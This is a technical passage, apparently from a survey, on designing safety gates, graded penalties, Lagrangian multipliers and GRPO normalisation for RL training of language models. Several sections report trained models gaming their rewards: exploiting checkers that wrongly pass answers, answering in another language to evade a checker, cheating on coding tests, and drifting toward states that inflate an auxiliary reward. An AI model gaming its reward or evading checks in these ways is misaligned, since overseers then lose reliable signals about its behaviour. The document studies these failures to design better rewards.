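G is 0 if the judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall, and 1 otherwise. The rubrics give pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2, compared with up to 5 for an essential criterion, but the veto applies regardless of weight. A response therefore loses all credit, even for a correct final answer, whether the pitfall is mild or serious.

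If the judge's reply is still missing or unintelligible after several retries, the response keeps its reward. This protects good responses from server faults, but it would also let through any response that reliably garbles the judge's reply. For a severe safety requirement, leaving unjudged responses out of the training batch would avoid both penalizing good responses and rewarding bad ones. Tian and colleagues did not train a version without the veto, so its contribution is unknown.

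### A gate as a large penalty

Any gate of this kind is also a penalty big enough to use up the whole reward, combined with a floor at zero. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, shows this in the scoring code for a benchmark of banking tasks. The formula for single-turn tasks is

r = G · f

where f is the weighted fraction of criteria that an attempt meets, and G is 1 if it meets all the mandatory ones and 0 otherwise. The code instead calculates

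r = max(0, f − m)

where m is the number of mandatory criteria the attempt failed. With no failures, both formulas give f. With one or more, f − m is zero or negative because f is at most 1, so both give 0.

The penalty and the floor have different effects. In one task, the required actions carry a weight of 0.17, so an attempt that fails only those has f = 0.83. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce its score to 0.33. A penalty of 1 without a floor would reduce it to −0.17, still higher than the score of a failed attempt that did less. Adding the floor to a penalty of 1 gives all failed attempts the same score.

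It also makes the scores nearly binary. Of 800 single-turn attempts by four models, 399 earned zero, 339 earned full marks, and 62 fell in between. This is harmless in a test like Bank-World, but in training it can remove much of the signal.

A penalty that grows with the shortfall can give the same rewards as the gate. Suppose the reward is max(0, h − λ · max(0, τ − s)). An answer whose safety score is d below the threshold gets zero reward once λ reaches h/d. In the chemicals example with a threshold of 0.9, that takes a λ of 2.1 for A and 7 for B. With λ at 10, all four answers get exactly the same rewards as under the gate at 0.9. An answer like B with a safety score of 0.89 would need a λ of 70, so the penalty matches the gate only for outputs that miss the threshold by a clear margin.

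In two recent experiments, a full gate worked better than a milder alternative. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trains a model to write programs that solve planning and optimisation problems, and a simulator counts how many rules each solution breaks. The soft version of the reward subtracts 0.15 per violation, with a floor at zero, so a perfect score reaches zero only after seven violations. Averaged over three seeds, the soft version had a lower pass rate than the hard gate. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to rewrite training data. Giving secondary rewards even to incorrect rewrites lowered the share of rewrites that passed the paper's checks from 74.96% to 71.58%, and the average maths score of a model trained on the rewrites fell from 21.12 to 19.52.

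Lv and colleagues tested a hard gate that did worse than a plain sum. Their gate relied on a language-model judge, while the first of these experiments relied on a simulator's count. Noise near the threshold could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

### What noise does to a gate

Suppose the safety score in the chemicals example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. An answer with true safety s then passes a gate at τ with probability Φ((s − τ)/0.1), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Its expected reward is h times that probability:

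| Rule | A: full detail | B: bounded answer | C: refusal with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gate at 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Gate at 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Gate at 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gate at 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

At 0.80, B's true score, B passes half the time and stays only slightly ahead of C. At 0.85, B passes 31% of the time and falls behind the refusal. A threshold needs to be well below the scores of the answers it should allow. At 0.60, two standard deviations below B's true score, noise rarely causes B to be rejected.

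The product rule gives the same expected rewards with or without this noise, because the average of h · (s + error) is h · s. If scores are capped at 1, however, errors can only lower C's score, and its expected reward falls slightly, to 0.29. Individual rewards also vary less under the product rule. B's reward has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.35 under the gate at 0.80.

A smooth gate also softens the jump. *What Broke & Why* multiplies the rewards for good behaviour by f · σ(f), where f is the correctness score. The multiplier rises from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 at f = 1, so partly correct answers earn partial credit. According to the same paper, strict gating still fails on tasks so hard that correctness is near zero everywhere, because the policy then has nothing to learn from.

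### A low reward is not a ban

Even a noise-free gate makes a rejected output less likely without ruling it out. At β = 0.1, twice the value used earlier, and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces B about 1,100 times as often as A under a noise-free gate at 0.5, and 3.8 times as often under the product. If the reference model produced A 1,000 times as often as B, the optimal policy with this gate would still produce A almost half the time. A developer who needs an output never to reach users therefore also has to check outputs after training.

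False passes weaken the gate further, and how much depends on whether the judge repeats the same error when it rescores a text. At a threshold of 0.5, A passes 31% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent each time it scores a text, training effectively uses the average rewards, 0.29 for A and 0.70 for B, and the optimal policy favours B by 58 to 1.

Now suppose each wording has a fixed error, so it always passes or always fails. About 31% of the wordings of A always earn 0.95, more than B can earn. The optimal policy concentrates on those wordings and writes A 3.8 times as often as B, which reverses the preference even though the error rate is the same. Under the product, fixed errors of the same size leave B ahead by about 3 to 1. Raising the gate to 0.7 puts B ahead by 11 to 1, because fewer than 1% of A's wordings pass.

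Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and found a similar split between errors that a policy can learn to trigger and errors that it can't. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" reduced true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of maths questions, and the model still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. But random errors can also make training fail, as when a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.

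Some repeatable errors also turn out to be mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined code training with weak test suites that passed incorrect programs. False passes persisted during training but did not increase in any of three model families, although nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs.

Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe one that answered in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. This limits the result for the gate at 0.85, where refusal won because the errors were drawn afresh each time. If the errors were fixed, the policy would find the wordings of B that pass and favour B over C by 18 to 1.

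### Choosing the threshold from labelled outputs

A threshold produces two error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable outputs that fail. Suppose passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and errors depend only on whether an output is acceptable. Writing a = 1 for an acceptable output and a = 0 for an unacceptable one, the expected reward is

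false-pass rate + J · a, where J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the first term, so J sets the strength of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the policy improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

J gives equal weight to false passes and false rejections, but false passes seem to do more harm. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, two noisy runs both had a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

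A gate that rewards helpfulness needs a positive J, and it must also give bounded answers more reward on average than refusals, which nearly always pass. If bounded answers (B) have a helpfulness of 0.70 and refusals (C) have 0.30, B's pass rate must be more than 43% of C's. An overall false-rejection rate can hide a failure to meet this condition because the passing refusals lower the rate.

These points lead to the following procedure:

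1. Sample outputs from the policy itself on borderline prompts. Have people label each one as unacceptable, a bounded answer or a refusal, without seeing its safety score.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the errors separately for the three groups.
3. Rule out any threshold at which refusals or unacceptable answers would earn more on average than bounded answers.
4. Decide on the highest tolerable false-pass rate, and take the lowest remaining threshold that meets it.
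5. Read the false passes. If they share a phrase or format, fix the judge, because the policy can learn to produce that pattern at almost any threshold.
6. Label a new sample during training and another at the end.

Here are invented results for 100 outputs of each kind:

| Threshold | Unacceptable answers passed | Bounded answers rejected | Refusals rejected | J, all acceptable outputs | J, bounded answers only |
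|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 48 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 84 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

With the helpfulness scores from the chemicals example, step 3 rules out a threshold of 0.9 because bounded answers would average 0.11 and refusals 0.26. Limiting false passes to 5% then gives a threshold of 0.7. Maximising J instead would give 0.7 if refusals count as acceptable outputs and 0.6 if only bounded answers do.

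Another common target is precision, the share of passing outputs that are acceptable. Choosing the threshold by precision would give 0.9 here, because precision doesn't count the good answers that the gate rejects. Gupta and Joshi found published advice supporting both precision and J, and list the choice between them as unresolved. For a safety gate, a limit on false passes has the advantage of specifying the acceptable risk directly.

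A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. Five false passes out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so checking a strict limit requires several hundred unacceptable outputs. The rates also change as the policy changes. For one checker that worked without reference answers, the false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason not to rely on a threshold chosen once, before training.

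## Setting the size of a graded penalty

A large enough penalty gives nearly the same rewards as hard rejection, and a very small one changes almost nothing. The useful sizes lie in between, and a developer can work them out from the scores of a few typical outputs.

### The range that works

With the threshold τ set to 1, the graded penalty formula becomes

reward = h − λ(1 − s)

In the household chemicals example, the answer with full detail (A) earns 0.95 − 0.55λ and the bounded answer (B) earns 0.70 − 0.20λ. The two refusals have perfect safety scores, so C always earns 0.30 and D always earns 0.05.

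| λ | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | A |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| 3 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | C |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | C |

A and B tie when A's extra helpfulness equals its extra penalty, so 0.25 = 0.35λ and λ is about 0.71. B and C tie when 0.40 = 0.20λ, so λ is 2. A λ below 0.71 therefore permits the violation, and a λ above 2 causes a refusal. Above 3.25, even the bare refusal earns more than B. B's lead is largest when λ is about 1.18, where A and C tie. At that λ, with β = 0.05 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy writes B about 26 times as often as either A or C.

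The range of λ that selects B can also be empty. If B's helpfulness were below 0.54 instead of 0.70, with the same threshold, A would win at every λ up to 1.18 and C at every λ above it, although B might still be the answer the developer wants.

Lowering the threshold widens the range:

| Threshold τ | Smallest λ that selects B | Largest λ that selects B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 4 |
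| 0.8 | 0.71 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | No limit |

If the threshold τ is no higher than B's safety score, B incurs no penalty and always beats the refusals. Noise in the safety score brings back the upper limit on λ. With the same random error as in the gate example (a standard deviation of 0.1) and τ at 0.8, B loses about 0.04λ on average, and C overtakes it once λ passes 10. As with a gate, setting the threshold somewhat below the scores of acceptable answers avoids most of this loss.

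A single λ also has to suit every prompt. If the unsafe answer to another prompt scored 0.8 higher on helpfulness and the same 0.35 lower on safety, λ would have to exceed 2.3 for the safe answer to win. With the threshold at 1, a λ that large would already make the model refuse the chemicals question.

### When the judge misses violations

Now suppose that a violation costs a fixed penalty F, but only if the judge detects it, which happens with probability p. If the violation raises the rest of the reward by g, it pays on average when

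g > p · F

A's helpfulness is 0.25 higher than B's. If the judge detects A's violation 40% of the time, the penalty F must exceed 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 to make B the better choice. At a detection rate of 10%, F must exceed 2.5.

The economist Gary Becker modelled crime in this way, with offenders weighing their gain against the chance and severity of punishment, as the essay *alignment as equilibrium design* recounts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model and an auditor for which monitoring takes resources. There, stronger penalties deter violations but also reduce the pressure to audit, so a developer with such an auditor cannot assume that p stays the same when F goes up.

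Judges also flag acceptable answers by mistake. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, finds that a fine can remove violations only if the monitor flags them more often than it flags honest behaviour. If the judge wrongly flags B with probability f, the penalty must satisfy

(p − f) · F > g

If the judge detects 40% of violations (p = 0.4) and wrongly flags 10% of bounded answers (f = 0.1), the penalty F must exceed 0.83 for the bounded answer B to outscore the violating answer A on average. F also has an upper limit, because false alarms reduce B's average score by 0.1F, while C, a refusal that the judge never flags, loses nothing. C overtakes B once F exceeds 4. A penalty can satisfy both limits only if p is more than about 1.6 times f. A judge that detects 15% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of bounded answers falls below that ratio, so any penalty large enough to stop A would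 also make refusal the best option.

In this formula, only the product p · F matters. A penalty of 0.7 at 40% detection and a penalty of 14 at 2% detection both give an expected penalty of 0.28, but they may not work equally well in training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against a reward model and audited a random share of the outputs. An audit replaced the output's score with the average from two stronger reward models and penalized the output if the first model had overrated it by more than a set amount. Rare audits with severe penalties barely improved on no audits, while raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% with the expected penalty held constant raised the trained model's win rate by about 4 percentage points.

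One likely reason is that training used eight outputs per prompt. At an audit rate of 2%, about 85% of these groups of eight contain no audited output, compared with 17% at a rate of 20%. But frequent audits also gave the policy more scores from the better reward models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. It still supports improving detection before raising the penalty.

A fixed penalty also doesn't train the model to favor milder violations over more harmful ones, because both receive the same penalty. Scaling the penalty with severity, as OpenAI does with its intermediate safety scores for minor violations, fixes this.

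### When a larger penalty changes little

Under GRPO, making a penalty larger can have little effect, because the algorithm divides the difference between each output's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. A larger penalty increases both the difference and the standard deviation.

Suppose an AI agent attempts a task eight times. Acting directly earns 1.0, and checking for danger first earns 0.9 because the check takes effort. One attempt acts directly and causes harm:

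| Attempt | Reward | GRPO signal, harm scored −1 | GRPO signal, harm scored −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, causes harm (1 attempt) | −1 or −8 | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| Acts directly, no harm (5 attempts) | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Checks first (2 attempts) | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Making the penalty eight times as large barely changes the signal against the harmful attempt, and it has no effect on groups where no attempt causes harm. If six attempts in such a group act directly and two check first, GRPO gives the direct attempts an advantage of 0.58 and the other two an advantage of −1.73, so the policy learns to stop checking.

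Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested larger penalties on a benchmark of 1,295 tool-use tasks. Every request was harmless, but a hidden hazard was present in 12.4% of episodes on average, and acting directly would then probably cause irreversible damage. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Penalty × 4 | Penalty × 8 |
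|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

Even the largest penalty left all three models less safe than before training. Shrinking a penalty can also have little effect. *TAR* (2026), which penalises agents for unnecessary searches, proves that the penalty's coefficient almost cancels out when all the outputs in a group would otherwise earn the same reward.

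The size of a penalty still matters under GRPO when it changes the order of the outputs. In the coding experiments of *hacktrace* (2026), a detected shortcut could still outrank an honest failure if the penalty weight was 1 or less. After 120 training steps with penalties based on two different detectors, cheating rates were 30–39% at a weight of 1, compared with 53% and 81% at a weight of 0.5. With longer training at a weight of 1, cheating fell to zero under one detector but remained at 50.9% under the other. Stronger penalties suppressed the shortcuts. In the agent tasks, by contrast, the harmful attempt already ranked last, so a larger penalty could not change the order.

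### Penalties that adjust during training

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose a limit on harm and let training find the penalty that meets it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language models. It has four steps:

1. People rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.
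2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings, giving a score R. A cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, giving a score C. The labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, since harmful answers should score above it and harmless ones below it.
3. The policy trains to raise R − λC.
4. The algorithm keeps a running average of the cost. If the average is above the limit, λ goes up. If it is below, λ goes down. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

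This is the Lagrangian method from constrained optimisation, and λ is called the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the speed. With α at 0.1 and λ at 2, an excess of 0.5 raises λ to 2.21, and a cost 0.5 below the limit lowers it to 1.81. The logarithm keeps λ positive. The method also divides the training objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates larger. At λ = 9, helpfulness has 10% of the weight and cost has 90%.

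Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness rose. The multiplier accounts for only part of these improvements, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds included prompts written to expose failures.

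In a more direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest values favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below the one trained with the adjusting penalty.

Once the multiplier settles, however, the policy maximises the same R − λC as it would with a fixed penalty of that size. The advantage must therefore come from finding a good value or from changing it during training. The fixed values tested included none between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have closed some of the difference.

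Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to solve a different problem. They trained a dialogue model on several reward models at once and found that raising each score beyond a certain point led to overoptimisation. These points depended on how strongly the reward models correlated, so testing each reward model alone would give the wrong points.

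"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first finds, for each reward model, the score beyond which further increases make the outputs worse, and then uses that score as a limit. Each reward model is weighted by its own multiplier, which adjusts as the score approaches the limit so that the policy stops gaining from raising it further. This improved the final evaluation compared with unconstrained training. Finding the limits requires an evaluation separate from the reward models, though a later variant searches for them during a single training run.

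### Limits on the average and limits on each prompt

Dai and colleagues originally aimed to make every answer harmless. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harmfulness score instead. Under this limit, harmless answers to some prompts can still compensate for harmful answers to others.

Suppose the limit on the average safety shortfall, 1 − s, is 0.2. B's shortfall equals the limit, and A's is 0.55. Suppose also that the chemicals question makes up a quarter of the training prompts, and the rest are harmless requests that the policy answers with no shortfall. If the policy always answers the chemicals question with A, the average shortfall is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14, which is within the limit. The multiplier then falls towards zero, which removes the incentive to write B. Adding more harmless prompts to the training data would allow an even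 larger shortfall on the chemicals question.

The same thing can happen within one prompt. If the policy saw only the chemicals question and the limit were 0.3, the most helpful policy within the limit would write A 29% of the time and B the rest.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" and note that it can make some answers too restrictive while others remain unsafe. Their method applies the safety constraint to every prompt, penalising each prompt that violates it and giving no credit to prompts that are safer than necessary.

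In the example, the plain average counts each harmless prompt as −0.2 and each chemicals prompt as +0.35. The result is −0.06, which satisfies the limit. Counting the harmless prompts as zero raises the average to +0.09, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises until the policy stops writing A. When the rectified cost is applied to each output, it is the graded penalty with a threshold of 0.8. Under that penalty, B beats the refusals at any λ if the safety scores are exact.

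The rectified average is never negative, however, so under the update rule above λ never falls, and it keeps rising as long as any violations remain. A noisy cost model will always score a few outputs as violations, so the penalty would eventually grow large enough to push the language model toward refusals, unless the developer caps λ or allows a small average violation.

Other successors changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires safety with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returned to a fixed penalty.

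Averages are also a poor guide when harm is rare. In the tool-use benchmark, an agent that caused harm every time it met a hazard would have an overall harm rate of only 12.4%. When Dong and colleagues tested GRPO with a multiplier on the harm rate, the three models still caused harm in 96.8% to 99.1% of episodes with a hazard. On a second benchmark, the multiplier lowered the harm rate compared with plain GRPO from 98.6% to 67.6% for Gemma and from 86.1% to 71.5% for OLMo, but raised it from 86.3% to 91.4% for Qwen.

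Their own method standardises the rewards, then sets each output's weight in training with the formula that Hahami and colleagues use to pool reward models, with κ = 0.5. In the group of eight attempts above, the harmful one would receive about 98% of the weight. The harm rate on the tool-use benchmark fell to 66.5% for Qwen, 81.6% for OLMo and 56.9% for Gemma. All three models were safer than before training and still completed at least 94% of the tasks that contained no hazard, but these harm rates are far too high for an agent that can delete data.

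### What a graded score preserves

A graded penalty needs a score that reflects how serious each violation is. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated electricity grid to measure how much useful information such a score contains. A language-model agent starts with several overloaded power lines and has to bring them all back within their limits, which usually takes several steps. The simulator calculates exactly how overloaded each line is.

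Their "geometric" reward scores a step that makes progress without finishing the job. For one type of violation, it is

0.6 × (share of total overload on lines that the step cleared)
+ 0.3 × (share of total overload that it removed from the other lines)
− 0.3 × (largest proportional increase on any line, up to 1)

Take two lines with overloads of 10 and 5, and three possible steps:

| Step | Admit or reject | Share of violations cleared | Geometric reward |
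|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the overload of 10 | Admit | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Clear the overload of 5 | Admit | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Cut the overload of 10 to 2 | Admit | 0 | 0.16 |

The admit-or-reject signal is the same for all three steps. Counting cleared violations distinguishes the third step from the other two but gives it no credit.

Zhou and colleagues scored every legal action in states where agents tended to get stuck, and checked the rankings against the true value of each action. The geometric reward failed to order 4% of pairs correctly, compared with 19% for counting and 63% for admit-or-reject. The admit-or-reject reward can also favor doing nothing over solving the problem. If each admitted step earns 0.5, eight steps that change nothing earn 4.0, while a three-step solution earns 1.5.

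The training results are less decisive. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on nine difficult scenarios, with five seeds per reward, and then tested it without the gate that had blocked bad steps during training:

| Training reward | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 77.8% |
| Geometric | 84.4% |
| Verdict only | 73.3% |
| Count of violations cleared | 66.7% |

The verdict-only reward gave the same credit to every step that made acceptable progress, but more for finishing and less for failing, so it was not a pure admit-or-reject signal. Zhou and colleagues compared a pure admit-or-reject signal only on ranking actions. The geometric and verdict-only results differ by 5 of 45 test runs, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. On 15 new scenarios, the geometric policy solved 14 and the untrained model solved 9.

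A graded score can still fail if it adds severities measured in different units, because one kind can dominate the total, as readability dominated the translation reward. In a small simulation with two kinds of violation, the more urgent kind had much smaller severity values, and training on the total severity never solved the task. Training with each kind scaled separately, as in the geometric reward, solved it every time.

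The simulator's exact measurements also make this a favourable case for grading. When Zhou and colleagues added noise, the geometric reward kept its advantage over counting until the noise was large. But a language-model judge may make systematic errors that random noise does not reproduce.

### Strict criteria inside a weighted score

Graded scores and strict rules can also work together. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score tool-using agents on four dimensions: safe tool use, safe inputs to tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Each dimension has a list of pass-or-fail criteria, whose weighted average runs from −1 to 1. Programs check all the criteria except whether the agent refused. Some criteria are strict, and failing one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. The reward is a weighted average of the four dimensions, with weights that depend on the type of request:

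| Request | Tool use | Tool inputs | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive but legitimate | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

A strict criterion therefore acts as a gate within its dimension but only as a limited penalty on the total. Suppose the penalty score is −1, all four dimensions apply, and an agent breaks a strict rule on tool use but is otherwise perfect. Its reward falls from 1 to 0 on a harmful request, to 0.41 on a sensitive one and to 0.78 on a harmless one. An agent that was perfectly safe but completely unhelpful would also earn 0.41 on a sensitive request, so breaking the rule would lower the reward as much as refusing a legitimate request. In practice a refusal may earn less, since it can fail criteria that require the agent to use a tool.

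Loye and colleagues compared this reward with two coarser ones. One used simple rules about refusing and calling tools, and the other used a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model. The table gives the average risk score over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 54.8% |
| Simple rules | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Guard model's verdict | 26.0% | 27.7% |
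| RUBAS | 15.9% | 24.8% |

Tool-calling accuracy was 79% to 83% under all three rewards, slightly below that of the untrained models. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training collapsed under both coarse rewards, while RUBAS lowered the risk score from 37.1% to 28.2%.

The advantage over the guard model could come from grading, having four dimensions, or using programs instead of a judge. Loye and colleagues' ablations varied the weights and removed whole dimensions, so they do not show how much the strict criteria contributed. Removing response safety reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score by 12.0 points, the most of any dimension. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered tool-calling accuracy by 3.8 points, so a dimension meant to improve safety can mainly support usefulness.

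## How the combined score reaches the training algorithm

Many of the experiments so far have used GRPO to train the policy. GRPO compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. This comparison can erase the difference between a large penalty and a small one, and can leave a strict rule with no effect.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO handles each prompt in four steps:

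1. The policy writes a group of G outputs, often eight.
2. The aggregation rule gives each output a reward rᵢ.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average)/(standard deviation).
4. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

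Suppose the four answers about household chemicals form one group:

| Answer | Reward, gate at 0.5 | Advantage | Reward, gate at 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full detail | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.70 |
| B: bounded answer | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0 | −0.70 |
| C: refusal with help | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.05 | −0.77 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

The stricter gate cuts the top reward from 0.70 to 0.30, but the top advantage rises slightly because an output's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

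If every output in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty. This happens whether all the answers are perfect or all are failures, and generating them takes as much compute as generating a useful group.

### How often strict rules produce identical rewards

When outputs either pass or fail, and each passes with probability p, the chance that a whole group gets the same reward is

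p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this formula to define medium-difficulty prompts as those with a pass rate between 20% and 80%, for which at least 83.2% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure. Real training prompts often fall outside that range. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that when every prompt got the same number of attempts, most groups of eight were all correct or all wrong.

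When an output must meet every requirement, the pass rate falls quickly as requirements are added. If an output meets each requirement 70% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five requirements 17% of the time, or all ten 3% of the time. The chance that none of eight outputs passes is then about 23% with five requirements and 80% with ten.

Real rubrics are less severe than they would be if their criteria were independent. With 27 independent criteria, each met 70% of the time, more than 99.9% of groups would contain no pass. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a single-group variant of ProRubric that required an answer to meet an entire medical rubric. All answers received the same reward in only about two thirds of groups, probably because criteria tend to be met or missed together and judges can be lenient.

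Training alone does not reliably fix the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that on many prompts where Qwen2.5 models earned no reward, they still earned none after a full pass through the training data.

### Larger groups or better-chosen prompts

A larger group is more likely to contain a pass, but it uses up outputs that could have gone to other prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, a budget of 256 outputs gives about 11 mixed groups with groups of 8, and about 6 with groups of 32. About 13 outputs pass in either case.

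Varying the number of outputs per prompt wastes fewer of them. The method in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) generates eight outputs for every prompt, then divides the rest among selected prompts, keeping the average at 32 per prompt. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which cuts a prompt from eight outputs to two if the policy got all of them right last time.

A widely used alternative, DAPO, generates extra groups and discards the uniform ones. At a 5% pass rate, it has to generate about three groups for each one it keeps. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) avoids this extra generation by predicting, before generating anything, which prompts will produce varied rewards. Its predictions removed most of the uniform groups in every configuration tested.

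Skipping prompts is a particular problem for a safety gate, because the policy most needs to change on the prompts where every output fails. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve visual Sudoku puzzles, postpones such prompts and brings them back once the policy's estimated accuracy has risen.

### Partial credit below the gate

With partial credit, outputs that all fail can still earn different rewards. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a question-answering model trained with groups of four outputs earned a point only for matching the reference answer exactly. The task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. When the reward was changed to score word overlap instead, it averaged 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

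*TRACE* (2026) recommends a formula that keeps most of the credit for outputs that meet every requirement:

reward = α · (product of the scores) + (1 − α) · (weighted sum of the scores)

With α at 0.9 and three equally weighted requirements, an output that meets two of them earns 0.07, compared with 1 for meeting all three. When no output in a group meets all three, GRPO magnifies the small differences between their rewards because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one output in a group of eight meets two requirements and the rest meet one, that output's advantage is 2.65 for any α below 1.

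In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models to complete household tasks in a text game, with a small extra reward for correctly predicting the agent's next observation. Most groups failed the task early on, so the prediction reward was often the main difference between outputs. The agents drifted towards situations where nothing surprising happened, and ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

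| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, dropping groups that all failed | 39.6% |
| Same, withdrawing the prediction reward early | 40.1% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% |

Neither reducing the prediction reward to a tenth of its original size nor increasing the group size from four to eight or 16 prevented the collapse. Omitting the division prevented it, but the prediction reward then brought no benefit.

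Predicting observations is only loosely related to completing a task, so this was a harsh test of partial credit. But more closely related scores can also mislead. *AdaC-GRPO* gave credit for partly correct Sudoku grids and found that this reinforced solutions that followed local rules but broke global ones. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a length penalty on wrong answers causes a similar failure. When every answer in a group is wrong, their scores differ only by length, so training pushes the policy towards writing almost nothing.

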